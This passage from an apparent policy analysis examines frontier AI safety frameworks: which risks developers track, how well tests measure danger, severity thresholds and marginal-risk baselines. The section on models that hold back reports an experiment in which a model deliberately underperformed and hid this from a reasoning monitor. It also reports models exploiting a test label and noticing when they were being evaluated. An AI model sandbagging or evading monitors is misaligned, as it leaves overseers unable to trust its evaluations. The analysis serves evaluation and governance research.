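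Neither OpenAI's framework nor Meta's lists the ability to break cryptography. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds describe automated attacks and the discovery of exploitable flaws, and Meta's three cyber outcomes concern break-ins, flaws in popular software, and large-scale fraud. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September, it described a model that could find unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems.

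A model that breaks cryptography could still fall under these categories. OpenAI's High threshold includes automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", and a weakness in a widely used encryption method might count as one. Karnofsky proposes a similarly broad tripwire, the ability to greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new cyber vulnerabilities, though his examples involve software.

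Flaws in software and flaws in the mathematics behind encryption need different defenses. A software company can often fix a bug with an update, but if the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, everyone who relies on it may have to switch to another method. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching to the newer standards several years from now, and have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. A threat model based on software flaws could easily underestimate how long people would remain exposed.

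This danger was foreseeable. Codebreaking is older than computers, and it's easy to explain how someone who broke a common encryption method could steal money or secrets. The danger would have met the plausibility criterion. The developers may have thought it too remote to mention, or already considered it part of cybersecurity.

The case partly supports Mowshowitz, since two published frameworks omitted a danger that was easy to describe. But both companies were already testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly to give defenders time to act. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

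Outsiders can't yet trace a path from these weaknesses to severe harm or estimate how likely that harm is, because the statement doesn't identify the affected cryptography and the companies are withholding their methods.

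## What should happen to a risk that cannot yet be measured?

Before OpenAI tracks a capability, it requires a plausible path to disaster and tests that "closely track" the potential for severe harm. These tests can only be proxies. In biology, for example, OpenAI asks models why a laboratory procedure failed. OpenAI doesn't specify how closely a proxy must track the potential for harm.

### Missing, misleading and worn-out tests

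For some risks, no adequate test exists. OpenAI moved nuclear risk to a Research Category partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. In its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

A test can also exist without predicting real harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on how it tested the model, explains why the company retired two biology tests. In one, models had to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, and other AI models scored the designs. OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell real improvement in biology from skill at copying the scoring models' mistakes. In the other, models had to identify which of several candidate proteins would bind to a target,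 without being told how many were correct. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out the number anyway, because a label in the test environment included the phrase "single_true".

Even a good test becomes less useful once models saturate it, which means they score too high for it to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI also retired both tests it had used to judge High cyber capability because models had saturated them. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily.

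OpenAI's criterion covers whether a test is possible and whether that test tracks the harm. It doesn't cover saturation, so a category can stay on the list after its tests no longer distinguish between models. This is sensible because a saturated test usually means the danger has grown.

### Why insist on a test?

The case for measurability is that developers who promise safeguards at a threshold need a way to tell when a model has reached it. Otherwise, the safeguards either never take effect or take effect whenever the people most worried about the risk persuade their colleagues. Outsiders also can't check whether the company kept its promise. With a test, people who disagree about a danger can at least agree beforehand on what score should worry them.

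The objection to requiring measurability is that a risk nobody can measure may be small or may be one nobody understands, yet developers make the same weak commitments in both cases. The requirement can also reward neglect, since a developer that never pays for a test of an awkward capability never has to track it. OpenAI partly guards against this by reviewing each Research Category periodically and having its Safety Advisory Group consider whether the evidence justifies a change, but it sets no deadline for having a test.

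This objection would be weaker if the tests for capabilities already on the list closely tracked the harm. OpenAI has tested biological capabilities since its first framework, but those tests track the harm less closely than the wording of the criterion suggests.

### What the biology tests can show

OpenAI calls its automated tests scalable evaluations and gives each an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. It uses slower investigations called deep dives, such as laboratory studies, to check whether the automated tests can be trusted. After seeing the automated results, the Safety Advisory Group can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive.

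For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI hypothesizes that a main barrier for novices is a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn by doing and rarely write down. It therefore gave Astra four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. It based the indicative threshold for three of them on roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores, and for the fourth, a multiple-choice test of unwritten knowledge, on the experts' most common answers.

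| What the test asks about | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra had passed three of the four tests. It passed the multiple-choice test only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct, reasoning that a model trained to refuse a dangerous question may still know the answer. OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated or close to it, and may retire them. Astra passed one of the other two tests and failed the other, even though both are about fixing experiments that went wrong.

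These tests may not closely track a novice's chance of making a weapon. They measure the model's knowledge, and a model may identify why an experiment failed without being able to guide a beginner through fixing it. OpenAI also drew on outside testing and earlier laboratory studies of how much models help people. As a precaution, it treated Astra as High, but it noted that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

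The evidence on the Critical threshold, which concerns novel biological threats, is even weaker. OpenAI used four tests in which a model predicts the results of biology experiments. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI found it "difficult" to choose an indicative threshold for them and relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four tests, so OpenAI decided it didn't need to treat the model as Critical.

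A model that falls short of a threshold in testing may still be capable of reaching it, because testing gives only a lower bound on capability, even though OpenAI uses the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. OpenAI nevertheless holds that some tests can help rule out a threshold, although passing them doesn't establish that the model has reached it. These positions are consistent only if the testers have come near the model's real limit, and they have to judge whether they have.

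An invented example shows why a low score can still be useful. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models have crossed a dangerous threshold. A test flags 9 of those 10, but also 18 of the 90 that haven't crossed it. Only a third of the 27 flagged models are dangerous, so a high score is mostly a reason to investigate further. Of the 73 models that the test clears, only one is dangerous. A low score on a rough proxy can therefore be reassuring even when a high score is weak evidence of danger, as long as dangerous models rarely score low.

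### Models that hold back

Models sometimes score low for mundane reasons. In July 2025, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, was testing ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks. During the tests, apparently because of a change to the product, the agent began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching and running code at length. On some tests it scored below o3, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI reported the problem along with the scores. Testers can notice and correct a failure like this.

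Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to notice. OpenAI made it a Research Category in April 2025. If a model did sandbag, OpenAI planned either to find a testing method that overcame it or to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored if it had tried. Both responses depend on detecting the sandbagging first.

By September 2026, OpenAI had evidence that detection could fail. It told Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and the model's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. A monitor read the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11% of the questions that the model had missed on purpose. Under the same instructions, it caught nearly all of those missed by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. On programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's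 sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." Because Astra was following instructions, these experiments show that it can sandbag and hide it, but not that it tends to do so.

To hold back during tests, a model also has to recognize when it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in 41% of samples at a high effort setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 51% of samples. Given this awareness and having had only three days for its tests, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehavior wasn't substantial evidence about how the model would normally act.

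Recognizing a test distorts a model's results more on tests of behavior than on tests of ability. A model may behave better than usual when it recognizes a likely test. A biology quiz is obviously a test, but recognizing this doesn't distort the score unless the model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI suggests treating results from models that reason about their graders much like results from a contaminated test, one whose questions the model saw in training.

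Sandbagging also makes proxy tests worse at ruling out danger, which is what they do best. If half of the dangerous models in the invented example hid their ability, the test would miss 5 of the 10 instead of one. The share of dangerous models among those it cleared would rise from about 1% to more than 6%. Sandbagging would undermine high scores less than low ones, because a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks.

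If models could deliberately underperform on any test without detection, OpenAI could no longer claim that its biology tests closely track the danger. Read literally, the measurability criterion would then remove biology from the tracked list just when OpenAI had most reason to keep it there. OpenAI would surely not do that, which suggests that it needs measurability mainly as a condition for adding a capability and should not use it to drop one.

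### Acting without proof

Developers have already had to decide what to do when their tests don't settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, which are sets of protections against misuse and theft. The company requires ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out.

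Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need the extra protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks, and some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic noted that models take longer to judge as they near a threshold. It also wanted practice with the new protections before it was certain they were needed.

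Anthropic's policy at the time required it to apply the higher level of protection unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 framework leaves more to judgment. It commits the company to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision.

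OpenAI faced a similar choice that July with ChatGPT agent, and the evidence was mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It set a new high on the test of published laboratory procedures but still scored below the median expert. On ten hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set an attacker back by months.

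OpenAI treated the agent as High although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and it reasoned that several small gains could together push a model over the threshold. This is a good argument, because a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor could pass a threshold without ever seeing a large change. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also told Fortune (2025) that the company lacked definitive evidence. A colleague said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards.

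*Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI used almost the same wording a few weeks later when it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology. The 2026 rating of Astra, made more than a year after the first, was still precautionary.

A precaution that lasts this long has practical and political drawbacks. Safeguards interrupt legitimate work, and they can make the next round of test results harder to interpret. Astra refused so many of the biology questions that OpenAI attributed the large jumps in some adjusted scores mostly to safety training, not to greater ability. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help create agreement about AI risks, but it found that its own uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one was a weak argument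 for action across the industry.

### How Astra went from "may" to "meets"

OpenAI had a better chance of resolving its doubt about cybersecurity, because a company can install real software on its own machines and let a model attack it.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. It based this conclusion, which it had reached only the night before, on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. A model meets the threshold if it can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks across many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

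The early evidence was weaker because Astra might have memorized some of the answers. In one ExploitBench task, it failed to exploit the flaw that OpenAI had given it but succeeded with a different one that it recalled and that was already public. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating much less text, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had known about.

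The strongest evidence came from laboratory attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and standard research tools. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra broke through the protections of a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra needed less than 12 hours to gain full control of a well-protected operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

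OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra met the threshold, citing evidence and evaluations it had gathered since August. The new benchmark had reduced the worry about memory, and the laboratory attacks had directly demonstrated much of what the threshold describes. OpenAI's biology tests cannot provide comparably direct evidence.

The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

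These results don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's. Irregular tested the model without access to the public internet, whereas OpenAI gave it web access, its highest effort setting and up to 64 helper agents. If tests give a lower bound on a model's ability, one success under good conditions counts for more than several failures under other conditions. Still, the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described success against two in its own laboratory. The direct evidence made the Critical rating reasonable, but OpenAI had to judge whether success against those two, together with the other results, showed an ability that would carry over to many more.

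The September change from "may" to "meets" affected Astra's release more than its development. OpenAI had already paused work that fell short of its new security requirements. After deciding in August that the model might be Critical, it had also begun to monitor all internal use of Astra with tools, in addition to the training and testing that it monitored for other strong models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to pose a Critical risk under the framework, and OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

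### Doubt on and off the list

When OpenAI has seriously doubted whether a model is below the threshold for a Tracked Category, it has often assumed that the model has crossed it. OpenAI now describes this as one of its safety margins. A Research Category has no threshold, so the same doubt leads mainly to more research. This difference is hard to defend as a response to danger, because OpenAI may know even less about the risks in a Research Category.

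But applying the precaution to every unmeasured risk wouldn't work, because if no test exists, a developer can't rule out the danger for any model, even a plainly harmless one. Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 was meaningful because the company had been able to place an earlier model well below the threshold but couldn't do the same for Opus 4.

A weaker criterion would be enough for that kind of decision. The developer needs a test that harmless models usually fail and that any dangerous model would pass if it tried. The test can be crude, provided it measures a skill an attacker would need. OpenAI's biology tests arguably do little more than this already. Developers could provisionally track a capability that has only a crude test, with the threshold set low enough to trigger safeguards early.

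This approach would cause more false alarms over time, because eventually every new model would pass a crude test. Developers would have to keep funding better tests or accept permanent safeguards on models that may not need them. If a harm could kill thousands of people, adding a few unnecessary safeguards is probably better than missing necessary ones. That may not be true for a vague danger with no clear path to harm, so developers would still need to apply the plausibility criterion.

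When a developer doesn't have even a crude test for a risk, it can tie the precaution to something it can measure. OpenAI does this with a model's ability or tendency to undermine safeguards. If it discovers either in a model that has reached High in any Tracked Category, it may require evidence that the safeguards would still work. This would cover Astra and the other models OpenAI treats as High in biology, but not a specialized model that stayed below High in every Tracked Category.

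## How much harm counts as severe?

OpenAI does not track a risk, even a plausible and measurable one, unless it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, would meet this threshold, but an attack that killed 500 would not unless it also gravely injured many more.

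### The published figures

California and New York have written much lower figures into law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, concerns the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

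New York adopted California's threshold of 50 people when it amended its RAISE Act. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set the threshold at 100 or more people and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amended version, which closely tracks California's law, on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's law gives no reason for choosing 50.

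OpenAI uses similar figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

The threshold for a catastrophic event in Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious threats, falls between OpenAI's threshold and those in the American laws. The Frontier Model Forum cites the register as a precedent, but found no standard figure among AI developers. Meta refers only to "severe, large-scale outcomes".

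| Document | People | Money | Must it be one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not specified |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
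| New York, RAISE Act as first signed (December 2025) | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| UK National Risk Register, catastrophic level (2025 edition) | More than 1,000 dead | Tens of billions of pounds | Yes |
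| Frontier Model Forum (2025) | "Many people", with no number | Tens of billions of dollars | Not specified |
| Meta, second version (2026) | No figure | No figure | Not specified |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times California's for financial losses.

### What the figures count

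An explosion that killed 30 people and seriously injured 60 would exceed California's figure but not the one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which counts only deaths. The difference may not matter much in practice, because OpenAI gives its figure as an example of what the framework includes and says the framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

The documents also imply different ratios of financial damage to casualties. On the same reading of its wording, OpenAI's bar equates one casualty with $100 million in damage. California's law implies $20 million, and the first version of New York's law implied $10 million. OpenAI's bar is therefore especially hard to reach through financial damage alone, which matters most for cyberattacks. An attack that cost $50 billion and hurt nobody would exceed every monetary figure in the table except the one in OpenAI's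 Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI counts economic damage, which could include the output lost when factories or hospitals have to close. California counts only property losses, tangible or intangible. New York's amended law, published by the New York State Senate, also excludes any fall in the value of shares. Without that exclusion, bad news that cut a large company's share value by a billion dollars in a day could count as harm, even if nothing was broken or stolen.

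The state laws set lower thresholds than OpenAI does, but they count harm only if it happens in certain ways. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision. A $5 billion cyberattack in which a criminal closely directed the model might therefore fall outside the definition, even though the damage threshold is $1 billion. OpenAI's cybersecurity category does cover attacks that people direct.

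### Worst case or expected loss

OpenAI's severity criterion concerns how bad a harm would be if it happened, whereas expected loss multiplies the size of the harm by its probability. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people has an expected loss of 100 deaths, the same as an attack that is certain to kill 100. A government that cared only about expected deaths would want to prevent both equally, but only the first is large enough for OpenAI's list.

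Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, criticize developers for mostly asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and not how likely that is. They argue that this can make limits too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may strengthen its defenses. As the example above shows, it can also make a list too lenient, because developers leave off smaller harms no matter how likely they are.

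The British register scores impact and likelihood separately. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They give a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen the top score for impact and a 5–25% chance of happening within five years. According to an older description of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials set a risk aside for later review if its worst case had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next one to two years.

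The British list also includes smaller harms, with lower scores. A destructive cyberattack on a water company is rated "moderate", a level that covers up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. OpenAI's severity criterion has no such middle level, so harm on that scale can't qualify a capability for tracking.

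The choice of scenario can matter as much as the figure. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reported that, in an earlier edition of the register, small chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks were rated "limited" and large ones "catastrophic". OpenAI avoids this choice because it needs only one severe threat model in an area.

There is a reasonable case for treating one huge accident as worse than its expected loss suggests. The Dutch nuclear industry does this with a formula, described by Koessler and colleagues, that caps the yearly probability of an accident killing 10 × N people at 10⁻⁵/N². The limit is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths (N = 10) and 1 in 100 billion for 10,000 deaths (N = 1,000), so an accident that is 100 times as deadly must be 10,000 times as rare.

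If both harms in the earlier example were yearly risks, the 1% chance of 10,000 deaths would be a billion times the Dutch limit for a harm of that size, and the certain loss of 100 lives would be ten million times its limit. By this measure the larger harm is 100 times as bad, even though the expected losses are equal. This supports OpenAI's decision to give the largest harms more attention, but it doesn't justify ignoring the smaller one, which is still far above its limit.

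### Harm spread over many users

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and causes one death a year for every million of them. It would kill 1,000 people a year, each in a separate incident. California's law and New York's amended law would not count these deaths, because both require the harm to come from a single incident.

Older safety rules could miss them too. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in many industries set one limit on the risk to each individual and another on the chance that a single event kills a group of people. Many set the individual limit at one in a million per year. The hypothetical chatbot would be exactly at the individual limit and would never reach the group limit.

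An individual limit works better for a power plant because far fewer people are exposed. American nuclear regulators apply theirs to people within a mile of a plant. If 10,000 people lived that close and each faced a one-in-a-million yearly risk, the plant would kill about one of them per century.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require a single incident, so it could in principle cover the chatbot. A thousand deaths in a year fall short of "thousands", but the total would pass 2,000 after two years, or possibly sooner if grave injuries are included. The framework sets no period for counting. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, though they note that this would leave out a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

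It's unclear whether OpenAI would add up deaths in this way, but it seems to do something similar for cyberattacks. It lists a large increase in the volume of existing attacks as one danger a model could pose at the High threshold in cybersecurity. Most of those attacks are far too small to be severe on their own, so the concern makes most sense if OpenAI considers their total effect. Adding up harm to separate users would be consistent with that. A harm large enough to count as severe would still have to meet the other criteria, including being immediate or irremediable.

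Lawsuits over ChatGPT raise this problem in practice. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide filed *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and that OpenAI had released it without adequate safeguards. OpenAI has denied liability. Other families and users have since sued, and some allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions.

These harms mostly affect people one at a time, so even if the plaintiffs proved their claims, the cases might never amount to a single incident with more than 50 victims. Whether they came near OpenAI's threshold would depend on how many deaths and grave injuries the chatbot had caused in total, which is hard to establish. If 90,000 of the hypothetical chatbot's billion users would have died from the same cause anyway, the extra 1,000 deaths would raise the total by only about 1%. Researchers could easily miss such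 a small increase or attribute it to something else.

### Is OpenAI's bar too high?

OpenAI argues that the worst risks deserve the most attention. A more practical argument for a high bar is that others can help deal with smaller harms. When a product hurts people a few at a time, victims can sue, as in the suits against OpenAI, regulators can investigate, and the company can change the product before many more people are hurt. Courts are much less useful after an attack that does $200 billion in damage, because few companies could pay for it and no payment could undo the deaths. Koessler and colleagues similarly think limits on risk are especially justified for AI developers where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company that builds on the model could be held responsible.

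However, lawsuits usually begin after people have been hurt, whereas a safety framework is supposed to prevent harm. A fixed bar also requires more precision than developers have. If analysts' estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, analysts can't reliably distinguish a threat that would kill 800 people from one that would kill 3,000, yet only the second is severe enough to put a capability on the list.

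A company that sets its own threshold for severe harm also decides how much danger other people should accept. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have better incentives and more legitimacy to make that decision, since the company earns the revenue while the public bears much of the risk. But regulators don't agree on a standard that AI developers could copy. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, different authorities accept yearly odds ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. For example, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat 1 in a million as acceptable, while Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations treat 1 in a billion as unacceptable.

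Koessler and colleagues propose that developers first state a limit on risk, covering both likelihood and severity, and then use it to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a company would accept at most an extra 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If ten groups attempted such an attack each year, its model could raise each group's chance of success by only about 0.01 percentage points. If just one group tried, the maximum increase would be 0.1 percentage points. The company would then look for the capability level at which a model would exceed that limit.

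This would make the company's choices explicit and let it apply the same standard to biology and cybersecurity. But the answer in this example changes tenfold depending on a guess about the number of attackers, and a company that wanted to release its model could choose the guess that allowed it to. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended in 2024 that companies use such limits to inform decisions but not to determine them, at least until estimates of AI risk become more reliable.

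Lowering OpenAI's figure might change less than the size of the gap suggests. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the harm very differently from the Preparedness Framework, but for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons, its two upper risk tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The worst plausible attack in these areas is large enough to meet either definition.

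The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't track. The lower death threshold probably doesn't explain the addition, because California's definition doesn't mention manipulation and OpenAI also wrote the document to meet European rules. For harms that reach people one at a time, a rule that added up the cases would probably make more difference than a lower threshold for deaths per incident.

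## New compared with what?

People could cause many severe harms before frontier AI existed. States built biological weapons, and criminals shut down hospitals with ransomware. OpenAI therefore requires a tracked risk to be net new, meaning nobody can currently bring about the outcome "as described" with existing tools without frontier AI.

The description of a harm can include who causes it, its scale and what it costs to carry out, so an old kind of harm can count as new. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in the United States, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory. A similar attack would count as new if a model enabled someone with only basic scientific training to carry it out, enabled the scientist to attack fifty cities at once, or cut the cost by nine-tenths.

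These qualifiers make the criterion much easier to meet than it first appears. Suppose the cheapest way to carry out some attack costs $150,000. Nobody can currently do it for $149,000, so on a literal reading, a model that saved the attacker $1,000 would make a net new outcome possible. Neither OpenAI's criterion nor Meta's specifies how big the change must be, though both companies partly make up for this elsewhere. OpenAI's High threshold in biology requires "meaningful" help, and Meta describes cyberattacks that take "significantly" less money or time than they would without frontier AI.

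### Choosing a baseline

How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline, the set of tools a developer compares it with. Marginal risk is the risk with the model minus the risk with the baseline tools.

OpenAI's baseline for biology is the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, but its baseline for AI self-improvement is how its own researchers worked in 2024. A model reaches High in that category if it helps them as much as giving each one a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI's researchers already had AI models in 2024, so this baseline seems to include frontier AI, which the net-new criterion excludes. Mowshowitz pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI would already have been very close to the threshold if it had measured from 2021, and asked why it could "start the clock" later. OpenAI may have wanted to detect acceleration beyond what its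 researchers had already gained, but the framework doesn't explain the choice.

Meta's second version never counts general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot, as an existing tool, whatever the year. It would count cheaper laboratory equipment that came on the market in 2025.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model needs safeguards. Suppose an attack costs $200,000 with the tools of 2021, $150,000 with AI models already on the market, and $100,000 with a new model. The new model saves the attacker 50% compared with 2021 but only 33% compared with the current market. If the developer requires safeguards for any saving of 40% or more, the model needs them only under the 2021 baseline.

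Both percentages are correct. The 33% measures how much this release would lower the price of the attack, which helps the developer decide whether holding the model back would do any good. The 50% is closer to the total effect of AI on the price, but it may include savings that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose better equipment alone would have lowered the price to $180,000. Under Meta's wording, the saving would be $80,000 out of $180,000, or 44%.

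Meta's baseline is in principle the most accurate of these, because it counts everything AI contributes and nothing else. But nobody can observe today's world without AI, so Meta would have to estimate the $180,000. OpenAI has to estimate less, because it can find out what people could do in 2021.

### Where the idea of marginal risk came from

Other industries used marginal risk before AI developers did. European transport regulators, for example, have a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. The paper found that people disagreed about the danger partly because they were studying different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

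They proposed a six-step analysis, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes:

1. Specify the threat model.
2. Analyze the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Analyze the defenses that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

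Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research could not show how much open models added to risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, compared with older technology. In an earlier policy brief, some of the same researchers had suggested comparing open models with either closed models or older technology. The two comparisons can give very different answers, as the invented attack shows.

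There is still little evidence on this question. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most current evaluations don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models.

### How small increases add up

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophic attack, and five new models each raise that chance by 20%. The first brings it to 1.2%, the second to 1.44%, and the fifth to about 2.5%. If every developer compares its model with the risk just before release and ignores increases below 25%, none of the five releases requires action. The second release would already exceed the limit if increases were measured from the original 1%, because the total increase would be 44%.

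The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Developers can prevent it by fixing the baseline at one point in time, such as 2023. But the Forum warns that a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to keep to one without common standards. A fixed baseline also ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. A moving baseline accounts for those changes, but it allows risk creep, and one irresponsible release can raise the baseline for everyone.

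The Forum found in June 2025 that its own members used different baselines.

| Developer | What it compares a model with | Does the baseline include other AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Tools available in 2021 | Only those of 2021 |
| OpenAI, self-improvement | Its researchers' work in 2024 | Apparently, those they used in 2024 |
| Anthropic, first assessment (June 2025) | A fixed 2023 baseline | None released after 2023 |
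| Microsoft (June 2025) | Currently available tools and information | Yes, including open models |
| Amazon (June 2025) | Public research and existing tools | Not specified |
| Meta, first version | Existing tools and resources | Yes, according to the Forum |
| Meta, second version | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | No |

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also warns that every model can look safe compared with the ones before it even as the total risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers disclose which kind of baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets that high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects particularly to judging each open model against the developer's previous open model, which it calls a "slippery slope". A company can withdraw a closed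 model if the total risk grows too large, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Percentages can also hide the size of the original risk. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so they want developers to state increases in absolute terms. In the example of the five models, the first adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack and the fifth adds about 0.4, even though both are increases of 20%. If a developer reported both the increase from its own model and the total increase since a fixed date, it would show risk creep without attributing all of it to that model.

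### When a rival releases first

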